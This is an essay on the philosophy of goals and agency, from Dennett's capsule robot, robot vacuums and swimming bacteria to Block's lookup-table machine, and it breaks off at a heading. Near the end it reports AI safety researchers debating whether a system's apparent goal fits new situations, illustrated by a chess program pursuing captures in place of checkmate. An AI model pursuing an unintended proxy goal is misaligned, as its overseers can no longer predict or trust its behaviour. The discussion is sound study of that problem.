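### Asleep until the year 2401

To persuade them, he asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. So you build a giant robot, put the capsule inside it, and go to sleep.

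The robot has to find energy and keep out of danger. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete or ally with their robots. You can't give it instructions while you are asleep, so it must set its own goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. It may choose badly, and another robot may even persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

If a machine's goals are all derived from its maker, then so are the robot's, however clever it becomes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people in a similar way, as "survival machines" that natural selection built because they preserve genes. Dennett argues that if serving as a vehicle for someone else makes the robot's goals derived, then our goals are derived too.

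Dennett stresses that natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no foresight or purposes. But it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He thinks this is enough to give hearts a job, just as the franchise holder's choice gave the drinks machine a new one. He says the same of brain states, and he and Haugeland conclude that a shopping list in your head has the same status as one on paper.

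If this is right, our thoughts and wants can be indefinite in the way that Q was. Dennett gives an example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to humans, have special wiring that responds to shapes whose left and right sides match. Braitenberg guesses that this is because hardly anything in nature looks like this except another animal facing you. Does the wiring signal that there is a symmetrical shape, that something is looking at you, or that there is a predator? We can argue about which answer makes the best sense of the wiring's job, but Dennett thinks there is nothing further to discover after that.

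### Are an eagle's wings for flying?

Searle answers that natural selection has no meaning to pass on. He writes that a green plant turns its leaves to the sun because of a growth hormone, not in order to survive, though plants that turn do tend to survive. He thinks Darwin took purposes out of biology. Searle even denies that the heart has any functions beyond its effects, and says we call some of those effects functions because we value them.

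Dennett replies that if so, an aeroplane's wings are for flying but an eagle's are not. On that view, a biologist who says that eagles' wings are for flying is no closer to the truth than one who says that they are racks for showing off feathers.

This is a bit unfair to Searle. He can say that eagles have wings because their ancestors flew with them, and that the second biologist is wrong about this history. But that reply would weaken his position, because he would be admitting that there is a fact, independent of anyone's values, about which effect of the wings natural selection favoured, and Dennett needs little more than this to say what a brain state is for.

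A better objection, from Jafarov, is that Dennett uses "derived" in two senses. Our ability to have thoughts derives from natural selection because natural selection produced it, while the meaning of a French sentence derives from French speakers because they use the sentence to express it. A girl may get her height from her parents, but whether she is tall doesn't depend on their opinion. Similarly, natural selection may explain why we get thirsty without making our thirst any less real or less ours.

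Dennett could reply that natural selection not only produced thirst but also fixed what it is for, just as the franchise holder fixed what Q was for. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the goal belongs to our genes and not to us. Dennett himself says that we can learn to ignore what our genes built us for and decide for ourselves what matters most. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children have a goal of their own that doesn't help spread their genes.

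This makes calling a goal "derived" a much weaker objection. If our goals can be our own even though natural selection built us, a robot you built might have goals of its own too. So Dennett is right that Searle can't dismiss a machine's goals merely by pointing to its maker. But Dennett hasn't shown that a goal is nothing more than the best interpretation of what a thing does, and Searle's paralysed patient is still some reason to doubt it.

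### Whose goal is a clean floor?

Suppose the mapping vacuum has recharged and sets off to finish the bedroom. On Searle's view, it doesn't want to finish the bedroom or anything else. The marks on its map may have real but derived meaning, like the marks on a road map, because engineers made them stand for pieces of floor. But when we say the vacuum is trying to clean, we are talking about it as we talk about the stone. According to a piece on Searle's book in The New York Review of Books, he thinks computers process information only because people have built them to be interpreted that way. The goal of a clean floor therefore belongs to the owner, and perhaps to the engineers, who wanted to make something that would clean floors.

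This seems right about cleaning but less convincing about the rest of what the vacuum does. If the owner moved out and left it running on a weekly timer, it would still go back for the corner it had missed, with nobody there to interpret its map. Searle can accept this as a fact about causes, but he would then have to say that returning to missed spots has nothing to do with goals, even though it is the main difference between the vacuum and the river.

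We can test Dennett's view by giving the vacuum a new job, as he did with the drinks machine. Suppose the owner replaces the brush with a phone that records the wireless signal strength in each part of the house. The robot used to mark a square "traversed" when it had cleaned there, and now does so when it has measured the signal there. If it misses a corner, it leaves a gap in a chart instead of a patch of dirt, even though its program hasn't changed.

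The manufacturer's intention doesn't permanently settle what the robot is for. Dennett sees no reason why a maker's intention should, and points out that someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. The vacuum's maker meant it to clean floors, but in this house it surveys the wireless signal.

In both jobs, though, the robot looks for floor it hasn't crossed and goes there. The drinks machine also responds to metal discs of the same size and weight in either country, but it does nothing to get any. We can find out what the vacuum goes after by studying how it works, without asking what anybody wants from it. So it makes sense to say that the clean floor is the owner's goal and covering the floor is the vacuum's.

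The vacuum's goal is still much more limited than the ones we gave the robot with the capsule. That robot could abandon its mission. The vacuum can decide to recharge or use the other door, but only in order to cover the floor, and it can't reconsider whether to cover the floor at all.

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a different condition. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske says we could make a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The machine would have to learn, so that its states came to stand for things through its own experience. The vacuum probably fails this condition. It learns where the bedroom is, but engineers had already decided what the mark "unexplored" would stand for.

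Dennett thinks the condition is arbitrary. Jerry Fodor asked whether a whistle blows to tell the learner that practice is over and mistakes now count. Dennett adds that if trial and error during one animal's life can give its states meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for states an animal is born with.

Engineers also work by trial and error, as Jones did with his crushed Cheerios. Dretske would presumably object that engineers assign functions to suit their own purposes, whereas natural selection has none. But if an identical vacuum had come about without anyone intending it, it would be odd to say that it had a goal of its own and the first vacuum did not, just because somebody had wanted the first to have one.

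## A swimming bacterium: goals without a mind or a designer

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar. Nobody designed it to do this, so we can't say that reaching the sugar is somebody else's goal, as we said that a clean floor was the goal of the robot vacuum's owner. It also has no brain, and few people would say it has beliefs. If it still has a goal, then something can have a goal without having a mind or a designer.

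### Running and tumbling

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by turning six to eight rigid filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* explains that flagella turning anticlockwise form a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in another direction. With nothing around to attract or repel it, the cell runs for about a second on average and tumbles for about a tenth of a second.

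The cell can't choose the direction of its next run. It can't hold its present direction for long either, because jostling water molecules may turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. It is also too small to compare the amount of sugar at its front and back. According to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, bacteria instead compare their present surroundings with their recent ones. If there is more sugar now than a few seconds ago, the cell becomes less likely to tumble, so it keeps going the same way for longer.

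A simple calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose a cell swims at 30 micrometres a second, and half its runs go straight towards the sugar and half straight away from it. Runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last one second. One run each way takes the cell 45 micrometres forward and 30 back. Including two tumbles, this takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell gets about a third of a millimetre closer every minute, even though it turns at random every time.

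The cell's memory is chemical, as *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes. When an attractive chemical reaches the cell's receptors, they reduce an internal signal that causes tumbling. Enzymes then attach small clusters of atoms, methyl groups, to the receptors, which restores the signal to its usual strength even if the chemical is still there. This takes a few seconds, so the methyl groups reflect how much of the chemical there was a moment ago.

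Like the early Roomba, the cell goes straight, turns in a random direction, and keeps no record of where it has been. But the Roomba turned the same way whether or not there was dirt ahead, whereas the cell turns less often when it is getting closer to the sugar. If we move the sugar, the cell will change course, provided it is close enough to detect the difference. So it steers towards sugar, if clumsily. Unlike the mapping vacuum, the cell has no record of what it has still to reach. If we wash all the sugar away, it will soon swim as if there had never been any.

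Like the thermostat, the cell uses negative feedback, but its feedback restores its usual rate of tumbling. The cell has no target amount of sugar corresponding to the 20 on the thermostat's dial. Within the range its receptors can detect, more sugar is always better.

### What the swimming was selected for

There are at least three accounts of how such a creature could have a goal without beliefs. They differ on our other examples, and the table gives the verdicts they seem to imply.

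| Account | What having a goal requires | Bacterium | Thermostat | Mapping vacuum | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Natural selection favoured the behaviour because of a certain effect | Yes | Only a goal from its designers | Only a goal from its designers | No |
| Organisation | The thing keeps itself in existence, and its behaviour helps it to do so | Yes | No | No | No |
| Field | Something larger outside the thing guides it | Yes | Yes | When it follows an outside signal | Yes, slightly |

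On a selection account, getting food is the goal of the cell's swimming because earlier cells that swam this way got more food and left more descendants. The account also explains how a cell can make a mistake. If it swims towards something useless, it fails to get the food that its ancestors got by swimming. A river has no ancestors, so nothing its water does can count as a mistake in this sense.

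Suppose a mutation reversed the connection between the receptors and the flagella, so that the cell tumbled more often when the sugar increased. The cell would drift away from its food, and nothing in it would correct this. But its descendants would probably die out, leaving cells with the right connection. Jones made a similar correction when he found that the Roomba's brush was scattering dirt. By the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, the cell alone would therefore not be an agent, but the cell together with the selection that produced it might be.

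Desmond (2023) argues in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* that if selection has in effect determined in advance what the cell will do in every situation, the cell causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. Desmond would attribute agency only where selection leaves several courses of action open and the organism itself settles on one.

But how a mechanism originated is a separate question from what it is doing now. The biologist Daniel McShea points out on a Duke University page that natural selection does not direct the bacterium while it swims. Selection explains why today's cells have these receptors, and the receptors help explain why this cell is heading for this drop of sugar. The comparison with a lawnmower is also a weaker objection if a machine can have a modest goal of its own, as the example of the mapping vacuum suggested.

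Wright's plankton are a bigger problem. They steer by light, which probably helps them escape predators. Suppose we put a lamp where following the light takes them to a hungry fish. If light controls their movement, they will go to the fish, even though a selection account implies that their goal was to avoid it.

Wright also thought that a behaviour's function could be a further consequence of reaching its goal. Okasha doubts this. If a cell gets sugar by swimming, and the sugar lets it divide, then selection favoured swimming both for getting sugar and for helping the cell divide. Which effect we call the function is partly convention, so we can always choose the one that is also the goal. The goal and the function are clearly distinct only when one merely tends to accompany the other, as dim light accompanies safety.

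An *E. coli* cell, too, can steer towards something other than what its steering is for. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't use. It steers as well as ever but gets nothing to eat. This is better described as reaching a goal that does the cell no good than as failing to reach its goal. We can learn what the steering is for from selection, but to find out what the cell is steering towards, we have to change the chemicals and watch, just as the experimenters changed the lamps.

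### A cell that has to keep rebuilding itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, look for the source of a goal in how the cell works now, not in its ancestry. A living cell is always wearing out. It survives because its chemical reactions keep rebuilding its membrane and enzymes, and those reactions would soon stop without the membrane and enzymes. They propose that a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

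- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane, but a gas in a bottle has a boundary only because of the bottle.
- **Asymmetry.** The system is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is doing the warming.
- **Normativity.** What the system does can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they answer to no such standard.

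Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent is the source of an action when it changes the conditions under which its surroundings act on it. A person diving off a cliff does this by jumping, and a gliding bird does it by tilting its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues also consider two other tests. The first is whether the thing supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. The second is whether changes in the thing predict changes in its surroundings, but a person who dives falls in almost the same way as a person who slips, so the measurements would look alike for most of the fall.

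A swimming bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and turns its own flagella. Its swimming can also fail, unlike a planet's motion, which always follows the law of gravity. The standard for failure doesn't depend on us, because a cell that never finds food will eventually break down.

The vacuum comes closest to this when it drives back to its dock, because it would stop running if it didn't. But a vacuum with a flat battery can be recharged, whereas sugar can't revive a cell that has fallen apart. Barandiaran and colleagues think we usually call robots agents because their parts hold together and they do something that a designer or observer finds useful. But in their view, a nonliving network of processes could also be an agent if the processes sustained one another in a similar way.

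A river resembles such a network, since flowing water deepens its bed and a deeper bed carries more water. But rain would run down a hillside that had no channel, so the flow doesn't depend on the bed in the way that a cell's reactions depend on its membrane. The river also doesn't adjust its flow to preserve itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare habits to a river and its bed, because habits also grow stronger the more an animal repeats them. They don't think a single habit is enough to give an animal goals of its own, and compare it to a parasite. In their view, an animal acquires such goals when many habits come to depend on one another.

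Barandiaran and Rama also require that the behaviour start because of the goal and adapt to disturbances or obstacles. After a success the animal should move on to something else, and after a failure it should try again, try another way or give up. They illustrate this with a mistake babies make. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it there. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. If the baby has to wait a few seconds, it tends to search in A again. Babies who fail to find the toy look more at the people around them, and psychologists told Barandiaran and Rama that some go on to search in B. The search in A might have been habit, but going on to B is good evidence that the baby wanted the toy.

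By these requirements, the mapping vacuum behaves more like a creature with a goal than the bacterium does. It sets off because there are squares left to cover, uses the other door if the first is shut, and returns to its dock when it finishes. The bacterium has only one method, and when it reaches the spot with the most sugar, it resumes its usual tumbling. But Barandiaran and Rama argue that a machine's designers or users assign its goals from outside, and that failure typically has no consequences for the machine. They also connect the kind of goal they describe with nerves and muscles, which would exclude the bacterium, although it still has the more basic needs of a living thing.

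Missing a corner surely does the vacuum no harm, but that doesn't show that the vacuum wasn't trying to reach it. Similarly, a thermostat in an abandoned house still regulates the temperature, even though nobody is there to benefit.

Adler's discovery is also a problem for the organisational account. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that their bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism, and say in a footnote that a part that follows a fixed standard regardless of the state of the whole doesn't make the system an agent. Yet *E. coli* swims towards chemicals that do nothing for its metabolism. Some of its receptors do respond to changes in its energy supply, so part of its steering may qualify. But it would be strange if the cell had a goal when it used those receptors and none when it used the others, since it runs and tumbles the same way in both cases.

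Some animals also have goals that lead to their death. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up its home river, spawns and dies. If all its goals came from the need to keep itself going, it would stay in the sea. We could reply that the journey helps continue the salmon's line, but that explains the goal by reproduction and ancestry, which the organisational account was supposed to avoid. We can't easily appeal to a web of habits either, because the salmon makes this journey only once.

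### The Milky Way and the dung beetle

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, are more interested in how a thing gets back on course after straying. Their answer, field theory, is that something larger, which they call a field, surrounds the thing and guides it wherever it is. The field can be the sound spreading from a ship that a torpedo is chasing, or the gradual change in sugar concentration around a bacterium.

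A more surprising example is the dung beetle, which has to roll its ball of dung away from the pile quickly and in a straight line, before another beetle steals it. Uneven ground keeps pushing the beetle off course, but at night it can use the Milky Way to correct its direction. McShea and Babcock make a similar point about the cells of a fruit-fly embryo. No single cell contains information about where it is in the body, but together the cells produce chemicals whose concentration varies from one end of the embryo to the other, and this variation guides how each part develops.

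Accounts that look only inside an organism or device leave out its surroundings, which also shape what it does. In water with the same sugar concentration everywhere, *E. coli* wanders at random, because nothing in the cell could direct it. Barandiaran and colleagues make the related point that the cell has no direct access to the concentration gradient and registers only a quantity that rises and falls as it swims.

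The chemical field alone doesn't determine where the cell goes. *E. coli* swims up a gradient of sugar and down a gradient of a harmful chemical. Both gradients provide the same sort of guidance, but the cell responds differently because of how its receptors affect its flagella. Likewise, the air in a room affects a thermostat's sensor, but the dial setting determines what temperature the thermostat will maintain.

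The vacuum fits field theory only sometimes. The early Roomba mostly turned because it had bumped into something, and McShea and Babcock contrast fields with direct contact, as when one billiard ball hits another. A vacuum that homes in on its dock's infrared signal is more like the torpedo. *Field goals* (2022) gives a similar example, a driverless car that satellite signals guide to a chosen point. But when we move the dock to another room and the vacuum drives to the dock's old location, no signal is coming from there. The vacuum may need outside signals to work out its own position, but its destination comes from its map.

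Field theory also counts a wide range of things as goal-directed. It implies that a charged particle in an electric field has some goal-directedness, a result for which the announcement of a seminar by McShea at CLEA, a research centre in Brussels, uses the word "outrageously". By the same reasoning, so does a river, since gravity acts on the water wherever it is. Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory includes too many physical processes. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run down, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to avoid running down themselves. Water flowing to the sea would be terminal, while a bacterium is targeted because it uses the energy from breaking down sugar to maintain itself.

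McShea and Babcock would reject such a sharp division, because they deny that only living things really have goals. Goal-directedness could instead be a matter of degree, with the river near the bottom of the scale. But we would still need to explain why the bacterium ranks higher than the river. If the reason is the cell's receptors, memory and flagella, then the most important part of the explanation is inside the cell after all.

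### Fact, bias or useful shorthand

Biologists often talk about goals. Okasha asks whether this talk states objective facts, reflects a human habit of seeing minds everywhere, or is a useful way of thinking that needn't be literally true. He gives different answers for three areas of biology.

In the study of animal minds, he thinks talk of goals is probably sometimes true. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young, and adjusts the performance to where the predator is and how it moves. Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. In other cases the same kind of explanation is a mistake. *Portia* spiders seem to study the ground and then take a detour to their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that they don't plan the route, but decide which way to go at each moment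 by whether they can see horizontal lines.

Evolutionary biologists say that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha thinks that bees don't want this, but that the description is still useful because it implies that a bee's traits all serve one overall end. That is usually true of an organism, and listing the function of each trait would not convey it.

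An animal's behavior does not always help it to survive and reproduce, though. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. For most of the day the ant behaves in ways that serve its own survival and reproduction, but its evening climb helps only the fluke. A biologist could not explain the climb by asking what the ant was trying to achieve.

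The bacterium belongs to the older debate about what embryos, body temperature and migrating salmon have in common. Okasha is most sceptical here, because he thinks we may only be projecting goals onto these processes unless each involves an inner state that represents its goal.

By that standard, *E. coli* does worse than a thermostat. The thermostat's setting corresponds to a temperature the room may not have reached yet, and the marks on the vacuum's map stand for floor it still has to cover. The bacterium's methyl groups stand only for how much sugar there was a few seconds ago. If the cell's wiring counted as representing the goal of finding more, then any mechanism that reliably produced a result would represent that result, and the marble's bowl would represent the marble at the bottom. It seems better to say that the cell really does steer towards sugar, which we can check by moving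 the sugar, but without representing where it is going.

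## A puppet and a table of answers: does it matter what is inside?

We can find out whether a bacterium steers towards sugar by moving the sugar, but we have to know its chemistry to say whether it represents where it is going. We can apply Dennett's criterion just by watching what a thing does, since it depends only on how well the intentional stance predicts that behaviour. In the early 1980s, two philosophers described things that would behave just as people do but seem to want nothing once we know how they work.

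### The Body

Christopher Peacocke imagined The Body, a human body with no brain that is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds an enormous list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and any present stimulation, so The Body always behaves as a human would. If it hasn't eaten all day, it goes to the fridge, and if the fridge is empty, it goes to the shop. We could predict all this by supposing that it wants food. But Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes Peacocke's verdict that The Body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

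Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, replies that the pattern we found is real but may belong to something larger than The Body. If the computer controls only this body, the two together are one agent whose brain is in an unusual place. If it coordinates several bodies, the computer has the goals and the bodies are its puppets. We already think this way when a radio-controlled car goes round the sofa and we credit the steering to the child with the controller.

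Peacocke's controller, though, is a list rather than a child, and if a list can't want anything, adding it to The Body doesn't obviously give us something that can. Byrne points out that our opinion shouldn't change if we shrank the computer and put it inside The Body's skull, so the distance to Mars doesn't matter. Nor does it matter whether there are Martians with plans of their own. If we had to know whether thinking beings controlled The Body, we would also have to know whether the Martians were puppets of Venusians, and whether the Venusians were puppets of Plutonians. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. To decide, we need to know whether acting on a complete list of responses could ever amount to wanting something.

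### Aunt Bertha on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that exchanges typed remarks with a judge for up to an hour and does nothing but look up its replies. Programmers have already recorded every conversation that would fit into an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

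Suppose the programmers decide that Bertha is bored and wants to go home. If we mention that the last bus leaves at five, the machine will probably ask whether we will be finished by then. We can keep predicting replies like this by asking what Bertha wants. Yet Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

Block is writing about intelligence, but his argument applies equally to goals. Having a goal must depend at least partly on what produces a thing's behaviour. If it consisted only in behaving in ways that fit the goal, including what the thing would do in situations that never arise, then any two things that would behave alike in every situation would have the same goals. Bertha and the machine would type the same sort of replies to anything, but she wants to go home and the machine doesn't. Unlike Searle's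 unconscious robots, this example doesn't rely on any claim about consciousness.

Block allows that something could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagines Martians who contribute to our journals and enjoy our films but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own and not theirs. He objects only to crediting something with intelligence for behaviour that copies somebody else's. A man could seem to be a genius by playing two chess grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. His moves would be aimed at checkmate, but only because the grandmasters had chosen them for that purpose.

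*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of how it processes information. A machine that keeps typing that it wants to go home but wouldn't move if a taxi came does behave oddly. But Block thinks programmers could in principle give a robot a table for everything it does, including getting into the taxi. The table could be finite because sense organs need only distinguish a finite number of inputs, which leaves only finitely many sequences of inputs to prepare for in any fixed time.

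### How big is the table?

Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

He also describes a smaller machine that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The number of entries then depends only on how many different things the judge could say. The machine needs 10¹⁵ replies to cover the judge's possible first remarks, 10³⁰ for the second, and so on.

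| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | A million people writing one every ten seconds, day and night, would take about 300 years |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | More than the number of atoms in the Sun |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | More than the number of atoms in the observable universe |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | An hour's conversation |

Block accepts that the machine may be physically impossible, though he suggests some ways to shrink it. The judge could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine could also imitate someone who gets bored and rambles, as most people would. But he admits that these changes only delay the point at which the number of possible conversations becomes too large. His main reply is that the machine's size doesn't matter, because a single logically possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

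Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, argues that logically possible exceptions don't matter much. Magnets attract iron and have a certain internal alignment. Dennett thinks that if physicists were asked whether something that attracted iron without this alignment would be a magnet, they would reply that finding one would give them more important things to worry about than what to call it. He says the same about believers. In his view, a brain full of sawdust or jelly couldn't have beliefs, because a believer needs internal structure that can change as its beliefs change. Finding something that plausibly had beliefs but lacked that structure would sink his "whole theory of mind".

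Dennett concedes a good deal here. He still starts with behaviour and looks for the structure afterwards, but he expects to find it. On this view, successful prediction is very good evidence of a suitable structure inside. The mapping vacuum shows why. It marks each square of its map in one of four ways, and a single square metre has 100 squares, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to mark it. If a vacuum finds the floor it has missed in one unfamiliar room after another, it can't be looking up what to do for each possible map.

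Block has another example that avoids the problem of size. A computer calculates the movements of every particle in your body and makes a robot do whatever you would do. It needs no table, and it could keep going for years. Block thinks the computer is only calculating trajectories, even when you are doing philosophy. But this case is much less clear than that of the table. For any brain state that makes you pursue a goal, the simulation contains a counterpart with corresponding effects. If having goals depends on inner causes, this machine may have goals.

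### Oscar Wilde's sleepless nights

Dennett also argues that the table would be a product of intelligence. A ship's navigator looks up answers that somebody worked out long before the voyage, and this shows foresight, not mindlessness. Similarly, if Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night composing and memorising replies to things people might say, we might admire him less, but the jokes would still be his. Dennett concludes that if we caught someone looking up replies in a giant table, we should still think an intelligent agent was at work, though we might not know who it was.

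Block can accept all of this except the suggestion that the machine might be the agent. Wilde's jokes were his because he thought of them and because he wanted to be funny. He could drop a joke if nobody laughed at it, whereas Block's machine would go on using the same jokes.

A real table makes the disagreement easier to judge. Chess programmers have used computers to build tables for practically every position with seven or fewer pieces, hundreds of trillions in all, by working backwards from checkmates. A program that only looks up moves in such a table will win from any winning position, whatever its opponent does. Bennett's unity condition doesn't exclude this program, because its moves in different endgames may have nothing in common except that they lead towards checkmate. And here we can't say the programmers thought of the moves, since some of the wins take hundreds of moves and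 are too deep for any grandmaster to follow.

Still, we have more reason to attribute the goal to the program that built the table than to the program that reads it. Suppose we changed the rules so that stalemate counted as a win. We could change the first program's description of a won position, and it would work out new moves. The second program has no such description, so it would go on avoiding stalemate until somebody gave it a new table.

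Part of Block's objection still holds. The same moves can come from a thing that is pursuing a goal or from a record of an earlier pursuit, and predicting moves that the record covers can't tell us which. Any possible record would cover only a tiny share of possible conversations, so the objection gives us no reason to doubt that the people we talk to want things. It matters more for simple devices such as a thermostat, whose whole behaviour fits into a table with three rows.

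### A compass and a strip of metal

If the inside matters, we need to know what has to be there. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of university course notes, explains Dretske's starting example, a compass. The earth's magnetic field turns the needle, so the needle indicates north whether or not anyone reads it that way. Dretske thought this was already a little original intentionality, but that a machine could acquire a richer kind only by learning.

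A compass needle's position is much less than a belief, because it is never wrong. If we put a magnet beside the compass, the needle correctly shows the direction of the magnetic field it is now in, and any mistake is in how we read it. A belief can be wrong, as when I see a cow at dusk and think it is a horse. Desires are even less like compass needles, because what we want usually doesn't exist yet, and nothing can indicate what doesn't exist.

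Dretske also worried about how meaning could cause anything. A vending machine, like the drinks machine in Panama, responds to a coin's physical properties and not to its value. My belief that the cat is on the mat makes me step somewhere else. But if brain chemistry alone moves my legs, the fact that the belief is about the cat seems to have no more effect on what I do than the coin's value has on the machine.

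Dretske's solution was to ask how the brain state came to control the movement. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some brain state occurs whenever the light is on, and with practice it comes to make the rat press. The chemistry explains how the paw moves today, but learning gave that state control of the paw because the state indicated the light. If it had indicated a smell in the next room instead, learning would have connected some other state to the movement. This is the sense in which Dretske requires a state to move the system because of what it indicates.

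A compass fails the condition because its needle doesn't control anything. The metal strip in a thermostat does better, because its bending both indicates the temperature and closes the switch. The strip would close the switch just as well if we bent it with pliers, so at any given moment its shape closes the switch, whatever caused that shape. But the engineer put the strip in the circuit because its shape indicates temperature, and would have used a different part if it had bent with the humidity instead.

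This explanation depends on the engineer's learning, not the thermostat's. If the strip warps with age and closes the switch at 15 degrees instead of 19, the room will get cold every night until someone repairs the thermostat, but the rat will eventually stop pressing if the light is no longer a sign of food.

We could build a heating controller that was more like the rat. It would have ten sensors around the house and learn to rely more on those whose readings led to fewer adjustments of the dial. A sensor beside the sofa might come to have more influence than one in a draughty hall. It would then control the boiler because of what it indicated, though no engineer had chosen it. But engineers would still have decided that fewer adjustments counted as success. Dretske's condition therefore does more to explain how a thing could get something like beliefs than how it could get a goal of its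 own.

### Driving on the left

In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), Searle instead requires that a rule guide the behaviour it explains, meaning that its content helps to cause that behaviour. When he drives in Britain, he follows the rule "Drive on the left". In a British car, this always puts the steering wheel nearest the centre line, so we could predict his driving equally well from the rule "Keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line". But he isn't following that second rule, which merely describes his behaviour, as the laws of physics do.

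We could find out which rule he follows by giving him a French car, which has its steering wheel on the left. If he followed the second rule, he would drive on the right, into oncoming traffic.

The distinction between rules that guide behavior and rules that only describe it is useful for machines too. The early Roomba was guided by a rule in its program, "turn away from whatever you bump into", while "cover the whole floor" only described the usual result. "Run to the sea" describes most rivers, but a river contains no rules.

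Searle would deny that even the Roomba literally follows a rule. He thinks a real rule-follower must at least be capable of becoming conscious of the rule, and must be free to break it or make exceptions, as when a driver swerves round a pothole. He applies this to his dog Ludwig, who is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off walls. Some cognitive scientists would say that Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule for calculating the ball's path from its angle, speed and elasticity. Searle objects that Ludwig could never become aware of such a rule, and that the explanation ignores the fact that Ludwig is trying to catch the ball.

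Searle says it is no accident that these features of rule-following occur together, and in people they usually do. But the French car would show which of the two driving rules the driver follows without our asking whether the driver was conscious of either. We could test Ludwig similarly with a ball that looks normal but hardly bounces. If he leaps to where an ordinary ball would have gone, he is relying on how tennis balls usually bounce. If he catches it anyway, he is probably just watching the ball. Either way, we would learn something about what guides him without having to settle what he could become aware of.

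### The eighth piece

AI safety researchers have argued about a practical version of this problem. In an online discussion, one proposed asking only how well the intentional stance predicts an AI system, not whether the system really is an agent. Another objected that the worrying predictions are about situations in which nobody has observed the system. If calling it an agent means that a certain goal fits its behaviour so far, the objector asked, why should we expect that goal to fit in new situations? The objector thought we would need other evidence, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce, and how its abilities have been changing.

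A defender of the intentional stance replied that we can require an interpretation to keep predicting well in new conditions. To find one that does, we will have to model whatever produces the behaviour. On this view, facts about a system's insides help us discover whether it is an agent, but being an agent still means being predictable in this way.

This defends the definition well. The rule about the steering wheel is the wrong account of Searle's driving even if he never drives a French car, because it would fail if he did. But the defence doesn't answer the practical objection, since two interpretations can fit everything a system has done and still lead to different predictions about what it will do next.

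Suppose two chess programs win a thousand endgames with seven pieces or fewer, always making the same moves. One looks up its moves in a table, and the other searches ahead for checkmate. In these endgames, we predict both equally well by saying that they want checkmate. But if we give them a position with eight pieces, the first program has no entry for it and can't choose a move, while the second goes on searching.

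Even if we know that the second program searches, we also have to know what it is searching for. If it was searching for moves that captured as many pieces as possible, and checkmate usually followed, it may spend the next game taking pawns when it could have won in two moves.

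## A simulated walker in a maze: turning the test into a calculation

Statisticians can choose between two explanations of the same behavior if both are stated exactly. Dennett never stated the intentional stance that exactly. Orseau, McGill and Legg made an early attempt to do so in *Agents and Devices* (2018), and their method produces a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

They compare two families of explanations. A device responds to each input in a fixed way. An agent does whatever best achieves some goal, though it may make mistakes. We start by giving the two families equal odds. Then we watch the thing and apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

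P(agent, given the path) = P(path, if agent) ÷ [P(path, if agent) + P(path, if device)]

### A yellow triangle and four balloons

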